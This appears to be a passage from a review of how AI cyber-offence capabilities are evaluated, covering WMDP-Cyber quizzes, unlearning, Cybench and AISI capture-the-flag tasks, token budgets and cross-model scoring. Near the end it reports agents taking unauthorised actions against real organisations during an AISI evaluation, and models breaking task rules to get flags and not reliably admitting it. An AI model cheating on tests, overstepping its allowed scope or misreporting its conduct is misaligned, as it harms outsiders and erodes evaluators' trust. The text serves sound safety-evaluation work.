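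Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a scale of hazard. General knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, is at the harmless end. The benchmark tests the middle range, which includes reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The ability to attack power grids is at the dangerous end. They hope that a model's grasp of the middle range indicates its grasp of the dangerous end.

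Sources give different numbers of cyber questions. The current paper lists 1,987 among the benchmark's 3,668 questions, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which uses the set, gives the same cyber count. Other sources give 2,225, which appears to date from the first release in March 2024. That release had 4,157 questions in total, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement. The team removed some cyber questions the next month because they were too long, according to the project's update notes on ecosyste.ms.

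| Topic | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | 14% |
| Reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) | 20 | 1% |
| Finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them | 1,242 | 63% |
| Exploitation (launching the attack) | 272 | 14% |
| Post-exploitation (keeping control of the machine) | 182 | 9% |

Li and colleagues focused on the third row because finding a weakness in a valuable target and writing an exploit for it is often the hardest part of an attack, and can take years. Once somebody has packaged a working exploit into a tool, much less skilled attackers can use it. Of the 1,242 questions in that row, 881 require the model to interpret machine code, a program function or raw network data. More than 40% of WMDP-Cyber therefore involves some reasoning as well as recall. That may be one reason GPT-4, the strongest model in the paper, got only 55.3%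 on the cyber questions but 82.2% on the biology ones.

### A sample question

Some WMDP-Cyber questions ask what well-known security tools are for. A harmless invented question of this kind concerns LibFuzzer, a free tool that programmers use to test their own software. LibFuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of slightly altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. The question is "What does the setting max_len limit?", with these options:

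- A. How long the test can run
- B. The size of each input
- C. The number of crashes it saves
- D. The memory the program can use

The answer is B. A model can get it right by recalling one line of LibFuzzer's public manual. It can also narrow the likely answers to A and B by inferring that "len" is probably short for "length".

An attacker who knows this fact still has nearly all the work left to do. They have to choose a program worth attacking, write code that passes LibFuzzer's inputs to the right part of it, and get that code to compile. Running the fuzzer for days may produce some crashes, most of them useless for an attack. The attacker has to recognise a crash that gives control of the program, write an exploit, get the exploit past the protections of a modern operating system, and deliver it to somebody who uses that version of the program. A model might help a lot with any of these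 steps, such as fixing code that won't compile, but a correct answer about max_len is hardly evidence that it can.

### What the score was a proxy for

Li and colleagues describe WMDP as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine its knowledge into the right sequence of steps. The questions also leave out much of what uplift means because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, they don't test whether a model would pass on what it knows in a helpful and timely way during a real attack.

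The team's evidence that the proxy works comes from biology. While writing the benchmark, they withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the team removed biological knowledge from it. This sensible check supports the idea that a model's knowledge of material close to the dangerous kind tracks its dangerous knowledge. But the private questions were written through the same process and in the same format, so the agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability than to validity. The team ran no equivalent check for cybersecurity.

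The paper's results allow a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's comparison between subjects. Four unmodified models took WMDP-Cyber, WMDP-Bio and the computer security questions from MMLU, a general academic test. Their WMDP-Cyber scores correlate 0.97 with their WMDP-Bio scores but only 0.88 with their MMLU computer security scores. Four models are far too few to establish that WMDP-Cyber mostly measures general knowledge or skill at quizzes, which is what these correlations would mean at face value. The small sample is especially limiting because the models range from Zephyr-7B to GPT-4, and the better ones do better on almost everything.

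### Checking whether a model has lost knowledge

The benchmark's second use is to check unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Li and colleagues' own method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and keeps that activity steady on ordinary text. They measured the effect by giving the same quizzes before and after:

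| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU computer security | MMLU college computer science | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 65.0 → 45.0 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 80.0 → 58.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the models lost most of the knowledge they had shown on WMDP-Cyber but little of their general knowledge. Their scores in introductory computer security also fell by 20 to 38 points, and defenders need that knowledge as much as attackers do. This drop is partly due to the method, but it is also consistent with the suspicion that WMDP-Cyber overlaps heavily with ordinary security knowledge.

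A quiz is a natural choice here because the aim is to measure knowledge, and there is no attacker to account for. Even so, a low score after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity text, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports the opposite problem. One version of its method strongly prevented the model from recalling harmful answers but not from recognising them among four options. A multiple-choice test would count that as a failure, although Sondej and Yang point out that recognising an answer is much less harmful than producing it.

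### Where other tests get their questions

Most other security quizzes avoid the expense of hiring experts to write questions. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) reports that language models generated questions for CyberMetric, SecEval and SecQA from textbooks and technical documents. Experts then checked the CyberMetric questions. *CyberCertBench* takes its own questions from websites where people preparing for professional certificates share exam material.

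Other tests draw on the field's reference works. CTIBench covers threat intelligence, the study of who attacks whom and how. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CTIBench's multiple-choice part as a mix of topics such as threat actors, detection and mitigation, along with public quizzes. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that SECURE focuses on industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories.

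| Test | Source of the questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Academics and security consultants | Stages of an attack, mainly finding and exploiting weaknesses |
| CyberMetric | Language model working from standards, books and papers, with expert checks | General security knowledge in nine domains |
| SecEval | Language model working from textbooks and documents | More than 2,000 questions in nine domains |
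| SecQA | Language model working from textbooks and documents | Computer security |
| CTIBench (multiple-choice part) | Threat-intelligence standards and public quizzes | Attackers, attack patterns, detection, mitigation |
| SECURE | Public catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques, official advisories | Security of industrial control systems |
| CSEBenchmark | A list of 345 knowledge points | Knowledge expected of a security expert |
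| CyberCertBench | Exam-preparation websites, with answers checked by hand | Cisco networks, Fortinet security products, industrial systems |

Of these, only WMDP-Cyber has questions written primarily about offence. A model could score well on the others by knowing a lot about defensive tasks, such as configuring a firewall, even if it knew little about attacks. When a language model writes questions from textbook passages, the answer tends to be a sentence in the passage, so such a test will favour definitions over judgement. Certification questions have the advantage that examiners designed them for working professionals. However, Keppler and colleagues note that users of the websites tend to share questions they found difficult or surprising, and that practical configuration tasks are underrepresented.

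### Guessing, and answering from the options alone

As the login question showed, blind guessing inflates low scores more than high ones. If p is the share of correct answers and k is now the number of options, the share that the model knows is about

(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 0.91 on four-option questions becomes (0.91 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.88. GPT-4's 0.553 on WMDP-Cyber becomes 0.40, and Zephyr's 0.282 after unlearning becomes 0.04. The correction is larger when there are fewer options. On the true-or-false statements that make up part of SECURE, 0.91 would become 0.82.

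The formula overestimates how many answers a model knows when the model can rule out wrong options, because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and can narrow the rest to two options each. It will score 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80 on average, and the formula will give an estimate of 73%.

Models can do better still by exploiting the answer options. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, tested three open models on WMDP-Bio by showing them the options without the questions. All three chose the correct option on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). With independent random guessing, they would all have been correct on only about 20.

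The share for WMDP-Cyber could be quite different, since a question about code may have four numbers as its options. When the options are words, their length can reveal the answer, because question writers often add qualifications to the right answer to make it strictly true.

When a model answers correctly without seeing the question, it doesn't always mean the test is flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding bad questions, gives the example of an item whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might use real knowledge to infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can for the right reason. The toolkit therefore also has models guess the missing question, and flags an item only if they pick the right option but reconstruct the wrong question.

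Seeing the options with the question also helps models that reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) replaced the correct option with "none of the above" on some questions in general academic tests. Most models' scores fell, by 2 to 15 percentage points. A model that has worked out the answer should see that it is missing and choose "none of the above", so part of the original score came from comparing the options.

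### Leaks, wrong answers and saturation

WMDP-Cyber has been online since March 2024, long enough for its questions to have entered the training data of most current models. The project protects two of its three download copies with a password, which keeps out automated crawlers, but the third is on Hugging Face, a popular dataset-sharing site. CyberCertBench's questions are even more exposed because they came from websites that are open to anyone, although Keppler and colleagues don't republish them.

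A leak inflates a model's score less if the model would have scored well without it. A model that would have scored 50% but has memorised a random fifth of the test will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60%, a gain of ten points. A model that would have scored 90% will gain only two points from the same leak.

Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect. If 4% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows everything will score 96%, and one that scores 99% has probably memorised the key. Exam-sharing websites rely on their users for answers, so Keppler and colleagues reviewed every question by hand and corrected or removed the doubtful ones, though they say some errors may remain. WMDP-Cyber also needed corrections. Within days of the first release, the team fixed a problem with how it had shuffled the answer options, and in April it corrected formatting and character-encoding errors. Scores from those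 first weeks are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones.

Keppler and colleagues found that leading models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on two more general quizzes, MMLU's computer security questions and CyberMetric80, a short version of CyberMetric. The MMLU set has only 100 questions, according to *MiST* (2026), a paper about training models for security work, and CyberMetric80 has 80. A score of 95% on 80 questions has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so CyberMetric80 can't distinguish a model at 95% from one at 99%.

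One remedy is to discard the easy questions. Keppler and colleagues made a harder version of CyberCertBench by dropping every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly, which removed about half. This spreads the scores out again, but it can also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Small models will usually be marked wrong on those questions, so the filter keeps nearly all of them while halving the test. An error rate of 4% could rise to almost 8%.

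### The case for the format

Despite these problems, multiple-choice tests have advantages over hands-on tests. Anyone with access to a model can run WMDP-Cyber with a single command, according to the *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests for language models. If the questions average 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the whole set is about a million tokens of input, which costs a few dollars with most commercial models. A developer can therefore afford to repeat the test every week during training. Nobody has to connect the model to a live computer system, contain hacking tools, or recruit participants.

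A large set of questions also gives a precise score. GPT-4's 55.3% on WMDP-Cyber has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, whereas a score of 50% on a dozen hacking puzzles has a margin of about 28. Multiple-choice scoring can also largely avoid refusals, because the model doesn't have to write a reply. Li and colleagues took as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability.

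Quizzes are particularly good at finding gaps in a model's knowledge. If 80% is taken as a typical pass mark, the best models passed CyberCertBench's Cisco networking questions. But the top score on configuring Fortinet's security products was 62.4%, and only one model passed the questions on a formal standard for industrial systems. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may have filled these gaps. A general hacking test could easily have missed the gaps, because its tasks might not have depended on those products.

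But missing knowledge matters less once a model can search the web. Li and colleagues' argument that a low score implies little help for attackers works best for a model that must rely on its memory. A model with no knowledge of max_len can find the manual in seconds if it has a search tool.

Multiple-choice tests do best on the first two links in Kane's chain of inferences, scoring and generalisation. Scoring is automatic, and evaluators can measure or correct its main errors. Generalisation is good for the test as a whole but can be poor for its parts. WMDP-Cyber has only 20 reconnaissance questions, so a score of 50% on them has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the model knows much about researching a target.

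A high score on a multiple-choice security test is reasonable evidence that a model knows a lot about security, if leaked questions and answer-option shortcuts don't explain the score. It is weak evidence of autonomous capability and weaker evidence of uplift. Li and colleagues suggest that a score above some threshold could mark a model for fuller evaluation, such as hands-on probing by experts. This use assumes only that dangerous models rarely score low, which is much easier to defend than assuming that models with high scores are dangerous.

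## How capture-the-flag tasks work and what solving them shows

A capture-the-flag task gives the model no answer options to compare, and a blind guess has practically no chance of matching the flag. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) assembled *Cybench*, the standard public set for language models, from 40 tasks used in four professional-level hacking competitions between 2022 and 2024. They chose recent tasks so that the solutions were less likely to be in the models' training data. This no longer protects the test, because the training data for 2026 models may well include published solutions to all 40.

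### One task from start to finish

In one Cybench task, the target is a small website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. The agent is a language model plus the software that lets it run commands. The evaluation software runs the website in one sealed-off environment and gives the agent another, which has a standard collection of hacking tools. The agent's instructions are to capture the flag, and they include the website's address and a list of its source files. The agent has copies of these files, but they contain a dummy flag. The real flag is on the running website, so reading the code isn't enough.

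The agent then works in a loop in which the model writes a command, the software runs it, and the model uses the output to choose the next one. In Zhang and colleagues' agent, the model received only its original instructions and its last three replies with their outputs, so it had to carry older findings forward in its notes. To solve the website task, the agent has to find the login details in the files, spot a programming error in the check on the one-time codes, and send the site a request that exploits both. The site then returns the flag.

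A program compares the agent's answer with the correct flag and awards 1 or 0. An agent that finds both mistakes but gets its final request slightly wrong receives the same 0 as one that never opened the files. A software fault can also produce a 0. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that agent tests depend on a lot of other software, where many bugs can occur. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every task and ran it automatically to confirm the task was solvable.

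Cybench tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag tasks in 2024. The best model solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished in 11 minutes or less, while the hardest task had taken a team almost 25 hours. With only 40 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

### Scoring with hints

Because many tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into smaller questions, called subtasks. The website task has five. The model must first identify the file that contains the login details, then answer three questions about the programming error, and finally give the flag.

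Splitting a task into questions, the last of which asks for the flag, allows three scores. The unguided score is 1 if the agent finds the flag without hints and 0 if it doesn't. The subtask-guided score is also 1 or 0 for finding the flag, but the agent works through the earlier questions first. The subtask score is the share of all the questions that the agent answers correctly. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, so its subtask-guided score was 1 and its subtask score was 0.8.

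The agent's only wrong answer was to the second question, which asked for the name of the file with the error. The third question includes that name, so the mistake did not hinder the agent afterward. Even when a question doesn't reveal an earlier answer, the agent learns from it that there is something to find and roughly what it is.

The unguided score is therefore the right measure of autonomous capability. The guided score is closer to what a model could do alongside a person who knows where to look, and a large gap between the scores would suggest that the model is better at exploiting weaknesses than finding them. But the guided score doesn't measure uplift for beginners, because the hints come from someone who had already seen the solution, and a beginner could not have supplied them.

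### Difficulty in human time

A score of 60% means little without knowing how hard the tasks were. Cybench measures difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the original competition took to solve a task. This measure is objective, but it reflects only the fastest of many teams and can include time that team spent on other tasks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead rates each task in its private collection, the narrow cyber suite, by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times and a model's results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task the model can complete with a given probability.

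The calculation fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b controls how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the curve gives 0.80, which works out as h / 4^(1/b). Take an invented model with h = 64 minutes and b = 1:

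| Time an expert needs | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |

Its 80% horizon is 16 minutes. If b were 2, the 50% horizon would still be 64 minutes but the 80% horizon would be 32, so horizons are comparable only at the same success rate.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. The estimate assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to those in the suite. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Leaving out any one model gives a newer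 estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested later, were well above both trends.

How far above is hard to determine, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. Solving all six still leaves the success rate on long tasks uncertain. If the six are a random sample of long tasks, a model that solves 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving them all (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Repeating the same six tasks doesn't reduce this uncertainty. AISI also has few human timings for them, so their lengths are uncertain too.

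AISI's capture-the-flag suite is close to saturation, and by 2026 it could barely separate models, though it had done so well a year earlier. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI has since built harder simulated networks, and by December 2026 two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

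### Putting different tests on one scale

Saturation makes it hard to track progress over several years, because tests that suited old models are too easy for new ones, and few evaluators run the old models on the new tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, deals with this by using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams.

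The simplest version, which CAISI used in its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results make it possible to put every model and task on one scale. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists Cybench as a historical benchmark, but Cybench results still help place models on the scale.

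CAISI sets its scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In the May evaluation, which pooled tests in five subjects including cyber, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

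This method assumes that a single ability explains all the results. CAISI's July scores on two cyber tests suggest that this is only roughly true. One test, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. The other, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. It gives the model both the flawed version and the fix, and scores the model on how powerful an exploit it builds.

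| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 22 points on the puzzles but by less than 3 on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview is slightly behind GPT-5.5 on the puzzles, by a margin that could be chance, and far ahead on ExploitBench. No single ability score can match both sets of results, so a model's place on the pooled scale depends partly on which tests are included. The choice of test matters most when a model is placed using only one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, using ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider confidence interval than the rest. That interval accounts for the uncertainty from having few tasks, but not for the possibility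 that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at browser exploits compared with other attacks.

### How the token budget changes the score

Elicitation affects hands-on scores much more than quiz scores, because an agent can keep working until it reaches the token limit set by the evaluator. Every command, output and line of reasoning uses tokens, and an attempt that reaches the limit without solving the task counts as a failure.

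AISI limited runs to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. With the security company Irregular, it also tried much larger budgets on some of its tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that about 8% of the AISI tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These longer runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60.

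The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If each doubling adds four percentage points, for example, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (about 4.3 doublings) adds about 17 points. Adding another 17 would require a budget of one billion tokens.

The effect on time horizons is even larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated 80% horizon of the leading models from about 2 hours to about 14. A model can solve every long task and still have a horizon of a few hours, because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, and failures on shorter ones lower it. The 14-hour estimate calls for some caution because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate comes from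 extending the curve beyond the data.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a human would need, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. The rate of progress an evaluator reports therefore depends partly on the token budget they chose.

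*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish the full curve of success against budget. Results at high budgets are informative about well-funded attackers, and results at low budgets about attackers with little money. For claims about uplift, the right budget is therefore whatever the attacker in question could afford, and most people who could get access to the model could afford $10 a run.

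Repeated attempts make a similar difference. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵). Some reports give the average success rate and others the share of tasks solved at least once, and a reader who confuses the two could badly misjudge a model. The second figure may be more relevant to an attacker who can try again without consequences. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt, a 5% success rate means $200 per success, which is probably less than the cost of hiring a professional for a day.

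CAISI tested the American models in the table with their system-level safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would get less help from the same models.

### Internet access

In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most testing in the autumn with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

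AISI gave the agents internet access because attackers have it and can use it to look up unfamiliar error messages and download tools they lack. An agent without a connection must rely on its memory and whatever the evaluator has installed, so restricting access could make a model look weaker than it would be when used by an attacker.

But internet access can also make a model look stronger than it is. Solutions to old competition puzzles are often online, so an agent may find one by searching instead of solving the puzzle itself. For a public set such as Cybench, cutting the connection may therefore make the score more valid. For AISI's private tasks, whose solutions should not be online, validity would improve less and the loss of realism matters more. Evaluators could recover some of that realism by giving agents saved copies of manuals and common tools. Even then, scores from before and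 after the change are not strictly comparable, and a small drop between two models could come from the new controls.

### Runs that break the rules

The flag shows that an agent reached the end of a task but not how it got there. Each AISI task has a defined scope and a set of rules, and in July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to go outside them. Nobody had prompted the models to do so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart:

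| Model | Share of runs with an attempt to break the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so each rate has a margin of error of at least two or three percentage points. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The rates are also minimum estimates, because AISI used another language model to find the attempts and it may have missed some. More capable models did not break the rules more often.

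Many of these attempts may have achieved nothing, but they could still have a large effect on a score. Suppose a model recovers the flag in 300 of 475 runs, or 63%, and breaks the rules in 60. The legitimate score could be anywhere from 63%, if none of the 60 attempts made a difference, to 51% (240 out of 475), if all of them produced a flag that the model would not otherwise have found. The automatic marking cannot show how many of the attempts made a difference.

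AISI therefore has people read the records of its runs before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected rule-breaking has inflated them. This review gives up part of the format's main advantage, which is automatic scoring. Asking the models whether they broke the rules can't replace it, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. In the worst case, rule-breaking makes an evaluation unusable. AISI cites an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which this problem badly affected the results.

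A shortcut around a task's rules often works only because of how the evaluator built the test. It may be good evidence that the model is resourceful or hard to control, without showing that it can exploit the weakness the task was about. An evaluator who simply counts it as a solve has mixed two constructs in one score. One could object that real attackers don't follow rules either, so getting around them is exactly the skill in question. This objection has some merit, and it is the kind of dispute about irrelevance that Messick described.

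### What a solve shows

A legitimate solve is good evidence that a model can exploit an isolated target that has a known solution and no defenders. This is much closer to an attack than choosing among four options. Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen tasks are effective proxies for real hacking, and some of theirs involve flaws that were found in real software. Even so, the format leaves out or simplifies a lot:

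| Part of a real attack | In a typical capture-the-flag task |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The instructions name it |
| Finding out whether it has a weakness | The evaluator guarantees one |
| Linking steps across several machines | The task usually tests one skill |
| Avoiding detection | Nobody is watching for the attack, and noise costs nothing |
| Turning access into harm | The run ends when the agent finds the flag |

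Every capture-the-flag task has a solution, so an agent rarely has a good reason to give up on one. On a real target it often would have a good reason, and high success rates on solvable tasks don't measure how well it decides when to give up. Evaluators also usually leave out most of the irrelevant material found in a real system.

Completing a whole attack is harder than the success rates on single steps suggest. If an attack needs ten steps and a model has an independent 90% chance of completing each one, it completes all ten only 35% of the time. Retrying failed steps would raise that figure, but on a defended network each retry gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

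How much uplift a solved task implies depends on what was holding the attacker back. Someone who has found a poorly protected server but can't write an exploit might gain a great deal from a model that writes one for $10. The same model might barely help a criminal group that already buys stolen passwords and mainly struggles to get paid without getting caught.

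## Whether knowledge scores and practical scores rise together

Among the soldiers, marines and sailors described earlier, written and hands-on scores had an average correlation of 0.47. Nobody appears to have published a similar correlation between security quiz scores and capture-the-flag results across many language models. The available evidence is a handful of cases in which a developer or research group gave the same few models both kinds of test, along with larger studies of other tests.

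### Three Grok models

xAI has published both scores for three successive models, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the card that xAI issued for Grok 4.20. The company tested all three without safeguards, so refusals probably don't explain the differences.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench | WMDP-Chem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
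| Grok 4.20 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

From Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 Thinking, the knowledge score rose by five points while the practical score fell by four. Only the rise is too large to be chance. WMDP-Cyber has about 2,000 questions, so its scores have a standard error of about 0.01, and the rise of 0.05 is four times the standard error of the difference. The practical test has 40 tasks, so a score of 0.43 has a standard error of √(0.43 × 0.57/40) = 0.08. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.11, which is much larger than the fall of 0.04. Confirming a four-point fall would take about 1,200 hacking tasks.

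These figures treat the two Cybench results as independent, which is too pessimistic because the models attempted the same tasks. The cards don't give results for each task, but the most favourable case for the rise from 0.43 to 0.53, a gain of about four tasks, is that Grok 4.20 solved everything Grok 4 solved and four tasks more. If the two models were equally good, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to favour either model, and all four would favour the same one one time in eight. So even the gain over the whole period could be luck.

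A single run of all 40 tasks can't produce a score of 0.39, because solving 15 gives 0.375 and solving 16 gives 0.40. xAI presumably averaged several runs or left out a task. Averaging reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from which 40 tasks were chosen.

Across the three models, WMDP-Cyber and Cybench scores correlate at 0.76, below the 0.997 that three data points require for statistical significance. If Grok 4.1 Thinking had solved two or three more Cybench tasks, the correlation would have been 0.97. WMDP-Cyber scores correlate more strongly with chemistry quiz scores, at 0.96. This would be expected if quiz scores mostly reflect a shared test method or general ability, but results from three models in one family can't establish that.

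### Amazon's Nova models

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared Nova Premier with its predecessor, Nova Pro, on a collection of public security questions and 40 public capture-the-flag tasks. Nova Premier did clearly better on the questions but no better on the tasks. The Amazon researchers concluded that its greater knowledge had not made it more capable of carrying out attacks.

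Their descriptions of six attempts partly support this. Nova Premier solved an easy task by recognising that a program was compressed, decompressing it and running it. On three cryptographic tasks it described a sound attack but never completed the calculations, as we'd expect from a model whose knowledge exceeds its skill.

However, Amazon's content filters were active during the test. On a task about unsafe handling of saved Python objects, Nova Premier outlined the attack, but the filters stopped it from writing the exploit. Such filters can hide improvement between models, because a stronger model that gets far enough to trigger them may score zero, just like a weaker model that fails before writing anything objectionable.

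Krishna and colleagues also suggest that safety training limited the model's performance on some of the other tasks. If so, the flat score is poor evidence of what the model can do, because a model that lacked the ability would get the same score. METR, which reviewed Amazon's separate tests of automated AI research, recommended repeating some of those tests with safeguards off. Doing the same for the hacking tasks would show how much the safeguards affected the score.

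Amazon's scoring also raises doubt because it counted the share of tasks solved "in a single response", which could mean one attempt per task or literally one message. One attempt is more likely, since the descriptions show the model running several commands in a row. If it was one message, the model couldn't run a command, read the output and choose the next command, which hacking depends on. Such a test could easily miss the improvement from one generation of models to the next. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that, in every benchmark it reviewed, the gap between a bare model and an agent with tools was larger than the gap between successive generations of models.

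Forty tasks are also too few to show that nothing changed. If the older model could solve 10% of such tasks and the newer one 20%, a comparison of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. Amazon's reading may still be right, but its test could not rule out filters, scoring or chance as explanations for the result.

In biology and chemistry, the same two models showed nearly the opposite pattern. Nova Premier gained only two points on WMDP's biology quiz and three on its chemistry quiz. Gains that small could be noise, because the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a different model, gives margins of error of about two points for biology and over four for chemistry. But Nova Premier gained 14 points on troubleshooting laboratory protocols and 13 on a harder test of finding and correcting mistakes in them, larger improvements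 that an evaluator relying on the quizzes would have missed.

In January 2026, Amazon published a second comparison, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). It reports that Nova 2.0 Lite, the newer model, scored above 85% on both CyberMetric and SECURE-CWET, one of the question sets in SECURE. On Cybench it improved on Nova Pro by 7.5%, which would be three of the 40 tasks if the figure means percentage points. The gain was in guided mode, where the model gets hints, and mainly on tasks rated easy or very easy.

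In one attempt, Nova 2.0 Lite found the flaw in a program and worked out which value in memory it had to change and what the new value should be. But it failed to build an exploit that made the change.

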